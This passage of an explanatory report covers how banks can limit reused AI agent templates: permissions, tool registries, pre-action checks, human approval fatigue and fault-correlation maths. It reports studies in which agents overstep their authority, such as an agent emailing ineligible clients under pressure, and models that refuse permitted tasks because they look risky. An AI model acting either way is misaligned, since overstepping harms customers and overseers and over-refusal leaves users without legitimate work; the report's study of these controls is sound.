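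The tasks were meant to tempt the agents, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in normal use. Some boundaries also depended on unstated professional norms. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 14.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentBoundary* that many models block forbidden actions well but fail at much of the work they should do. They wrote 1,000 sets of four related tasks, varying whether a task looked risky and whether the agent had authority to do it. The table shows six of the 17 set-ups they tested.

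| Model | Routine-looking but forbidden: safe runs | Risky-looking but permitted: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 66.4% | 90.2% |

The two Qwen results suggest that the ordinary version could do most of the permitted tasks but refused them because they looked dangerous. If a bank relied on such a model to refuse dangerous requests, its agents might also refuse to discuss fraud alerts or overdue debts.

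These safety scores look far better than those in Cao and colleagues' test. Differences in the models and the tasks may each explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues' forbidden tasks were disguised versions of harmful ones, whereas many of Cao and colleagues' shortcuts were merely unauthorised. Models may recognise harmful tasks more reliably than tasks outside their approved scope. If so, the instructions given to them will be a poor defence against out-of-scope reuse, because such reuse often looks like helpful work.

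### Permissions

Permissions limit an agent regardless of what the model understands. An agent with a read-only credential can't issue a refund, even if an attacker persuades it to try. This needs no experimental proof, provided that the credential is as narrow as the bank believes, but Amazon's default roles for agents show that it may be broader.

Stricter permissions could also have prevented much of the overstepping in Cao and colleagues' test. The researchers deliberately gave agents more tools than the tasks required, and many of the shortcuts depended on that extra access.

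A department that adapts a template might widen its permissions, so the central team also needs a way to cap them. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can attach a permission boundary to an agent's role. If G is the set of permissions in the agent's own policy and B is the boundary, the agent can use only

G ∩ B,

the permissions that appear in both. A department could add refunds to G, but the agent still couldn't issue them unless B allowed refunds too. AWS recommends boundaries for all agent roles, along with temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes.

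Agents that call other agents need a similar rule. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that when k people or agents pass a job along a chain, the last one may use only the permissions that all of them hold:

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ.

A read-only invoice agent then couldn't get a bill paid by asking a payment agent, because the payment agent could only read records while working on that request.

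### Registries of allowed tools

A registry lists the tools that agents may call. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends that software block every tool not on the list and that each entry name a specific version. Without a named version, an agent could start using one that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connection to change data.

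A registry that exists only as a document can't stop an agent from exceeding its approved scope. Sending all tool calls through one gateway isn't enough either. With Amazon's gateway, for example, any agent that can reach the gateway can use a new tool as soon as someone adds it, unless the customer has added a separate policy that denies access by default.

Registries could also record which environments each tool is suited to. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots. Each "capability package" lists the permissions it needs, its level of risk, how to undo its effects and the environments it suits. A package might be limited to simulations or require a person's approval. A similar label on the invoice template could list the countries, user groups and connections it is approved for, and the platform could check each new deployment against it.

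In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' system intercepted 96% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61% of the violations that arose during a task. The 61% figure mostly reflects an assumption, because the researchers had set their simulated detectors to notice 60% of violations on average.

*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar contracts for reusable business skills. Each contract fixes a skill's authority and where it may run. A prototype made the expected decision in all 256 artificial cases, but Liu and colleagues haven't tested their main hypothesis.

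### Checks before each action

A check on the action itself might stop OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing the subscription, but a payment permission or a registry would not. OpenAI distinguishes enforced checks from advisory ones. An enforced check applies a fixed rule, such as a maximum payment, and blocks any action that breaks it. An advisory check can use a second model to look for ambiguous actions and recommend human review. The fixed rule is more dependable but covers only what its author thought of. OpenAI advises against relying on advisory checks alone where an agent must never act without approval.

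Some checks also need to account for the agent's previous actions. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and email a supplier, but emailing the supplier after reading the file could leak its contents. Tallam's design can therefore block an email because of what the agent read earlier in the session. A prototype made each decision in less than 10 microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Tallam has yet to test the full design on live agents.

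An extra check can improve an agent's judgement, but it can also keep the agent from finishing its task. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning just before it acts. Across ten set-ups, agents completed 18 percentage points more of the tasks that looked risky but were permitted. Their safety on tasks that looked routine but were forbidden rose by 5 points, although it fell in two set-ups. Cao and colleagues had less success with a harness that makes the agent plan first. It cut the share of runs in which one Qwen model overstepped from 61% to 8%, but among the runs where the model kept to the rules, the share in which it finished the task fell from 94% to 23%.

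### When people approve by reflex

A person can also check each action, but people tire of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. After approving many requests, users stopped paying close attention.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though that could just mean that nearly all the requests are harmless. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, reported by the software site Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 (14%) and an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

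Anthropic used the study to support making the classifier the default for most customers. A bank clerk may also spot a bad refund more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command. Still, the decline within a session fits older research on automation that Hsu and colleagues cite. When a system is usually right, checking it rarely seems worth the effort, and the person watching it becomes slow and disengaged.

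Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. A bank might do better to ask a clerk to review one batch of refunds, with the reasons for each, than to interrupt the clerk 50 times. OpenAI adds that reviewers should see what an action will do and which record it will affect, not just the name of a familiar service.

Organizations can use logs to detect reflexive approval. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A clerk who approves a refund in two seconds hasn't read a case file that takes five minutes to read. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be right most of the time.

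Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the bank knows that the clerk should reject every one. Software has to intercept each planted refund before any money moves. The bank also needs many planted errors, because if a clerk catches 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 68% to 99%. Hsu and colleagues add that staff need protection against punitive use of the results. They also say it is an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

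### The Platform Baseline Profile

A bank doesn't have to set all of these limits separately for each agent. Several large US financial institutions have shared platforms on which their teams build agents. Hsu and colleagues propose that each such platform carry a certificate of its own, called a Platform Baseline Profile. It sets a ceiling on everything the platform's agents can do:

- No agent acts with more autonomy than a stated maximum, unless it passes a stated check.
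- Software makes any action outside a stated list unavailable, instead of leaving a written policy to forbid it.
- No session can reach data outside what it has authority to use.

Because the claim covers every agent, a single counterexample disproves it. To qualify, a platform must have six properties, which assessors can test:

1. a maximum level of autonomy, enforced in software
2. a closed registry of skills and tools, with version numbers and standards for admission
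3. a permanent record of what each session had permission to do
4. technical barriers between separate sets of data
5. version control over the technical components that the profile covers
6. a map of which agents depend on which components

Each agent on the platform still has its own profile, which names the platform's profile and lists the platform's limits among its controls. One independent check of the platform serves all its agents, which reduces the work of approving each one separately. The platform's profile also covers faults that a review of one agent could miss. For example, if a shared credential template is too broad, every agent has the same excess access, but no individual profile would show the shared cause.

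If an agent gets past the ceiling, every approval that depends on the ceiling becomes void. A material change to the platform also voids these approvals, whereas an update to one skill should affect only the agents that use it. Suppose the bank runs its 200 invoice agents on such a platform and the ceiling fails. If each agent needs an hour's check after the repair, the checks will take 200 hours, half of the bank's expert review time in the earlier example. Until the checks are finished, the bank must either switch the agents off or run them without valid approvals.

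Hsu and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. First, the certificate covers only containment, not the quality of any particular agent's work, so an invoice agent could stay within every limit and still report the wrong total. Second, every approval beneath the certificate depends on it, so a defective certificate undermines them all. The critics' worry about copied faults in templates then applies to the platform. Hsu and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to test a platform's agents against attacks at this scale.

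The platform's ceiling must also allow everything its most powerful agent needs to do. If the bank wants even one agent to issue refunds, the ceiling must allow refunds, so it no longer prevents a team from adding them to the invoice template. To prevent that, the bank would need a lower ceiling for read-only agents, either on a separate platform or through permission boundaries.

### The three reuses under these limits

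| Limit | (a) Second department | (b) Card disputes | (c) Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Still fit | The new team will probably rewrite them | The new model may follow them differently |
| Permissions | Keep the agent read-only if the new credential matches | Block refunds, unless the team can raise the ceiling | Still block refunds |
| Tool registry | Allows the same search tool | Blocks a refund tool not approved for this template | Stops the change only if it also covers models |
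| Check before each action | Allows normal searches | Can flag refunds as outside the task | Needs retesting with the new model |

Software handles reuse (a) well because it can compare the second department's credential, tools and model version with the approved template in seconds. This comparison covers much of the quick scope check that supporters of template libraries have in mind.

In (b), the main control is the agent's permissions, which reliably block refunds as long as the team that deploys the agent can't change the upper limit on those permissions. They don't stop the team from giving the agent new instructions and using it to answer customers' questions about invoices. Requiring a staff account to sign in would keep customers from using the agent directly, but an employee could still type in their questions for them.

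In (c), permissions limit the damage a worse model could do. If the registry also covers models, the platform can suspend the agent automatically until it passes a retest.

None of these limits can reliably detect why someone is asking a question. Suppose an employee in accounts asks the invoice agent which self-employed suppliers often have disputed invoices, then passes the answer to a colleague who decides those suppliers' loan applications. The employee has signed in, the search is read-only, and the invoices come from the approved country, so the log shows an ordinary query. But the reviewers never considered whether the agent's answers were accurate or fair enough for lending decisions. If they tested it mainly with large companies' invoices, they also never considered how it performs on self-employed people.

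The bank could ask users to state a purpose and attach it to the agent's temporary credentials, much as OpenAI suggests for tasks. Software could then refuse a request whose stated purpose was lending decisions, but it would still accept the same request from an employee who entered "invoice query".

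## How much out-of-scope reuse cancels the benefit?

Since software will let some out-of-scope reuse through, a bank needs to know how much of it a template library can absorb before staff would be safer building their own agents. A simple calculation gives a limit. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for agents. Let

- b be the chance of a serious fault in an agent that a team builds separately
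- t be the chance in a template used within its approved scope
- o be the chance in a template used outside it
- q be the share of deployments that are outside it.

The average chance of a fault in the library's deployments is (1 − q)t + qo. If t is below b and b is below o, the library has fewer expected faults than separate building as long as

q < (b − t)/(o − t).

With b = 10%, t = 2% and o = 25%, the limit is 8/23, or about 35%. The table applies these rates to 200 deployments. If teams built all 200 separately, the bank would expect 20 faulty ones.

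| Share outside the approved scope | Expected faulty deployments |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.6 |
| 20% | 13.2 |
| 35% | 20.1 |
| 50% | 27 |

If o is no higher than b, the library never does worse, however many teams misuse it. This is quite possible, since a template that requires sign-in and contains no passwords might be a poor fit for card disputes and still be safer than what a hurried team would build.

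The limit is sensitive to all three fault rates. It falls to 17% if o is 50% and rises to 62% if o is 15%. If separately built agents improve so that b is 5%, the limit falls to 13%. Platform-wide controls can prevent many of the mistakes on Microsoft's list, so they could make a library less valuable by making separately built agents safer, unless they also reduce the faults in templates.

### Harder jobs and costlier faults

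The formula uses the same b for every job, but the jobs outside a template's scope may be harder for everyone. An agent that refunds customers is probably more likely to have a serious fault than one that answers questions about invoices, whether or not it comes from a template. Let b₁ be the chance of a fault in a separately built agent for a job within the template's scope, and b₂ the chance for a job outside it. The library then has fewer expected faults if

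q(o − b₂) < (1 − q)(b₁ − t).

With b₁ = 10% and b₂ = 20%, the limit rises from 35% to about 62%. Comparing a misused template with an easy job done well would therefore exaggerate the harm from reuse.

The limit is lower, however, if faults outside the scope do more damage than faults inside it. If each does five times as much, the left side of the inequality is five times as large and the limit falls to 24%. A bank that counts faults without weighing them by damage could easily reach the wrong answer.

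### The same average with a different spread

Suppose each of the bank's 200 deployments has a 10% chance of being faulty. Even a correct average doesn't show whether the faults are independent or all come from one mistake in a shared template.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faulty deployments | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | About 4 | 60 |
| Chance that none is faulty | Less than one in a billion | 90% |
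| Chance that all 200 are faulty | Practically zero | 10% |

The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4, if the faults are independent, and 200 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 60, if the fault is shared. With independent faults, the bank can plan for about 20 failures. With a shared fault, it will probably see none, so its record will look excellent despite a 10% chance that all 200 fail together.

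Separately built agents are not fully independent either, since many use the same model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that decision-making systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. If the faults of any two deployments have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for n deployments, each with fault chance p, is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

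A correlation of just 0.1 raises it from about 4 to about 19. Building agents separately on the same supplier's model may therefore produce less variety than critics of templates expect.

### When the spread matters

If every faulty deployment costs the bank the same amount, only the expected number of them matters. The spread also matters when damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, staff might be able to do the work of 20 broken invoice agents by hand, but not the work of 200.

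If the damage grows with the square of the number of faulty deployments, separate agents that each have an independent 10% chance of a fault have an expected damage of 418 units (20² plus the variance of 18). A template with a 2% chance of a fault shared by all 200 deployments has an expected damage of 0.02 × 200², or 800 units. The template is worse on this measure, even though it has one-fifth as many expected faults. To break even, its chance of a fault would have to fall to about 1%. If most of the cost is the engineers' time, the template is better because they have one fault to diagnose instead of 20.

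The bank could limit the damage by using several templates. If it divides the 200 deployments evenly among m templates with independent faults, the standard deviation falls from 60 to 60/√m, so four templates would halve it. But the same 200 hours of review would give each of the four 50 hours, and less thorough reviews could make each template more likely to have a fault.

A regulator has more reason than any single bank to care whether banks share a template. Suppose 50 banks each have a 10% chance that their invoice template is faulty. If each wrote its own, about five would have a faulty one. If they all bought the same one, there would be a 10% chance that all 50 had a faulty one. Each bank faces the same risk in both cases, so none has a reason to pay for variety. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines a similar conflict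 in banks' investments. A bank can reduce its own risk by diversifying, but if many diversify in the same way, more of them may fail at once.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming that sharing one system is bad just because planting a single crop is. They mainly consider hiring, where the number of jobs stays the same even if every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, so the algorithm changes which people go without a job but not how many. That argument doesn't carry over to faulty agents, because their number isn't fixed. They also argue that discrimination and other problems may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on a single system, and this argument does apply to agents.

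### Faster detection and repair

Suppose each faulty deployment has a 1% chance per day of revealing its fault. A faulty agent built separately would then take 100 days on average to reveal its fault. If 200 deployments share the same fault, the chance that at least one reveals it on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, so the bank would usually learn of it within a day or two.

The benefit depends on the repair reaching every deployment. The table shows the expected deployment-days of exposure, from the start of a fault to its repair, based on an assumed 10% chance of a fault.

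| | Time to repair after detection | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Separately built agents | 2 days | 2,040 deployment-days |
| Shared template, linked deployments | 2 days | 63 deployment-days |
| Shared template, copied deployments | 242 days | 4,863 deployment-days |

The 242-day figure is the average delay when maintainers changed a container's base image by hand. The shared template does about 30 times better than separate agents when repairs are quick, but more than twice as badly when they are slow, even though the bank learns of the fault almost at once.

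Quick detection helps less if the damage is immediate, as when 200 agents make wrong payments on the first morning. The calculation also assumes that each deployment has an independent chance of revealing the fault. If the fault leaves the finished work looking normal, as many unsafe actions did in Zhou and colleagues' tests, all 200 users may miss it for the same reason.

### Surveys of agents that exceed their scope

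No public source gives q for agent templates. The nearest figures come from surveys, mostly paid for by companies that sell security for agents.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, late 2025 | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions; 8% said they never did |
| Enterprise Management Associates, 2026 | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | 65% had seen agents act outside their intended scope |

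Zenity also helped write the questionnaire, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity's chief executive described violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone outside the 8%. The survey supports a weaker claim, since the 53% said violations happened "occasionally or sometimes".

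The other survey's 65% includes near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reported that 29% of respondents had seen a measurable impact, while about 36% had caught the problem before it did material harm.

Neither survey measures q, because both count organisations instead of deployments. If an organisation has 100 deployments and each has an independent 1% chance of going out of scope, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A finding of 65% is therefore compatible with a rate per deployment far below or far above the illustrative limit of 35%.

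The surveys also cover a different problem, in which an agent exceeds its limits while doing its original job. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. In reuse (b), a team gives the agent a different job, and the agent may follow its new instructions perfectly.

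### Incomplete inventories

An organisation needs a list of its agents to calculate q, and many don't have one. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents. Okta sells software for managing identities, including those of agents.

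Audits are better evidence because auditors check records instead of asking managers for their impressions. GAO found that the IRS's inventory of AI uses omitted several tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. GAO had earlier audited 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five were comprehensive. These inventories cover AI in general, but their gaps suggest that a bank shouldn't estimate q from the deployments teams choose to register, because teams that have gone outside the approved scope may be the least likely to register.

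*How AI should be used in radiology* examined the intended-use statements of commercial AI products and found many incomplete or ambiguous. If a supplier doesn't state which patients a product is for, nobody can count how often hospitals use it on patients outside its scope.

### Measured use in cars

Carmakers also design driver assistance for particular roads. *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT in which volunteers spent four weeks driving cars with systems meant for freeways. Drivers of one model used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for 40% of their freeway miles and 7% of their miles on other main roads.

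The 7% is a share of driving, whereas q is a share of the system's use. If someone drove equally far on both kinds of road, about 15% (7/47) of the system's use would be outside the intended roads. Drivers also varied widely around the 7% average, and one used the system for 41% of miles on those other main roads. Some manuals said only that the systems were for "highway use", so drivers may not have known they were outside the limits.

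*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a study of 47 cars, also found that most use was on motorways and that serious misuse might be rarer than expected. Neither study shows how often staff misuse agents, but a platform that logs each agent's tools, data and users could measure this in a similar way.

### How much riskier is a template outside its scope?

The closest survey evidence on o and t comes from Teleport (2026), which sells access controls for AI and other software. Among 205 infrastructure and security leaders, those who said their AI systems had too much access reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those who limited access to what each task needed. Excess access is one way to leave an approved scope. But these are again rates for organisations, the respondents judged their own systems, and an incident may have led an organisation to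 discover that its AI had too much access.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, ran a controlled experiment with an agent at a simulated Hong Kong investment firm. The agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A manager then sent six messages pressing it to reach more people. When its instructions listed all three client conditions, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions said only that it helped with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15.

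The paper's main comparison is 2 runs against 13, but the 2 came from a test with only three messages. The difference is still large, and it suggests that a template is much riskier if its conditions exist only in the reviewers' memories. However, the paper doesn't compare approved uses with unapproved ones.

The result also depends on what counts as a fault. Even with the conditions written down, the agent searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs under pressure, but emailed them in only four. t is therefore 27% if a bank counts only the emails and 100% if it counts the searches. Both figures come from runs with deliberate pressure, and in ten runs without it, the agent never widened its search.

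Voroshilov's results are also relevant to reuse (a), where a second department deploys an unchanged copy. With one set of records, the pressured agent ignored the rule about professional investors but followed the one about consent. With another set, it ignored the consent rule in all 15 runs, because doing so added the most people. Identical agents can therefore break different rules in different departments. The main experiment used one model and invented records, so it doesn't show how often this would happen at work.

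### Off-label prescribing

Medicine has much better data on the use of approved products outside their approved purpose. Regulators approve each drug for particular conditions, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use.

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) estimated that 21% of the uses of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those off-label uses had little or no scientific support. The off-label share varied greatly by drug, reaching 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. Out-of-scope reuse in a template library could also vary by template, with a few versatile ones accounting for most of it.

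The definition of scope matters a great deal here too. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed about 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021:

| What counts as outside the approved use | Share of prescriptions |
|---|---|
| The patient has no condition for which the drug is approved | 25% |
| The condition linked to the prescription is not an approved one | 44% |
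| The patient has no approved condition, or has one that makes the drug inadvisable | 67% |

The same prescriptions fall well below the illustrative 35% limit under one definition and far above it under another. A bank that checked only whether an agent's task was approved could similarly miss deployments that use the wrong data or serve the wrong users.

#### Harm from off-label use

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and about four-fifths of those lacked strong evidence.

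| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk compared with approved use (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

Off-label use with strong evidence was not clearly riskier than approved use, although the interval includes increases of up to 38%. Being outside the label seems to matter less than lacking evidence for the new use. If a department has tested a template thoroughly for a new task, the bank should probably extend the approved scope instead of treating the deployment as a violation.

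Some of the difference may come from the patients. Dreischulte, an expert quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, said that people who receive off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable to begin with. The same problem would affect a study of agents if teams with the hardest jobs were the ones that used templates outside their approved scope.

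Not every study finds more harm from off-label prescribing. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* examined 534 prescriptions at an Italian children's hospital and found adverse reactions for 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of approved ones. Patients taking two or three off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction, but the study had only 230 patients, and taking more drugs of any kind can raise the risk.

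#### From drugs to agents

If out-of-scope reuse raised an agent's risk by the same 44%, a template with t = 2% would have o = 2.9%. That is far below the illustrative b of 10%, so the library would provide a net benefit at any q. Out-of-scope reuse could cancel the benefit only if o were more than five times t.

There are good reasons to think that out-of-scope reuse of agents could be worse than off-label prescribing. A doctor chooses an off-label drug for a patient they can examine and follow up, whereas a department may not realise that it has left a template's scope. The drug also stays the same when it is prescribed for another condition, but a team that reuses an agent may give it new tools. One faulty deployment can affect thousands of customers. The prescribing studies also have no equivalent of b, because patients don't make their own drugs when a doctor refuses to prescribe one.

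### Measurements that would settle it

A bank could measure each part of the calculation with records and tests it already has, or could easily start to keep.

| Unknown | Measurement |
|---|---|
| q | Pick running agents at random and have two reviewers separately compare each with every condition of its approved scope |
| t and o | Run the same kinds of safety test, with realistic data, on templates inside and outside their scope |
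| b | Run those tests on separately built agents that do the same jobs |
| Shared faults | After finding a fault in one deployment, test the others for it |
| Exposure | Record when each fault began, when someone noticed it and when each copy received the repair |

The bank should pick the agents from sign-in and network logs, because its inventory may omit the ones that matter most. Reviewers could sort the violations into Cao and colleagues' four categories: data beyond the agent's authority, tools used for another purpose, people or records outside the target, and activity that continues after a one-off task. Logs can also show access that an agent has but doesn't need. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) from Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, applied this method to 2.4 million users of business software and found that they used only 4% of their permissions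 in 90 days.

Estimating q would take fairly little work. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen deployments were out of scope, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which would suggest that the true share was below 35%. The fault rates are harder to estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between t = 2% and b = 10%, researchers would need about 140 deployments in each group, or 280 in total. Even a bank with 200 invoice agents would have too few, so several banks would have to pool their results.

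The fairest comparison would randomly assign departments to use the template or build their own agent, with the same platform controls for both. Otherwise, careful departments might choose the template and make it look safer than it is. Researchers should also record what departments do when the template doesn't suit the job.
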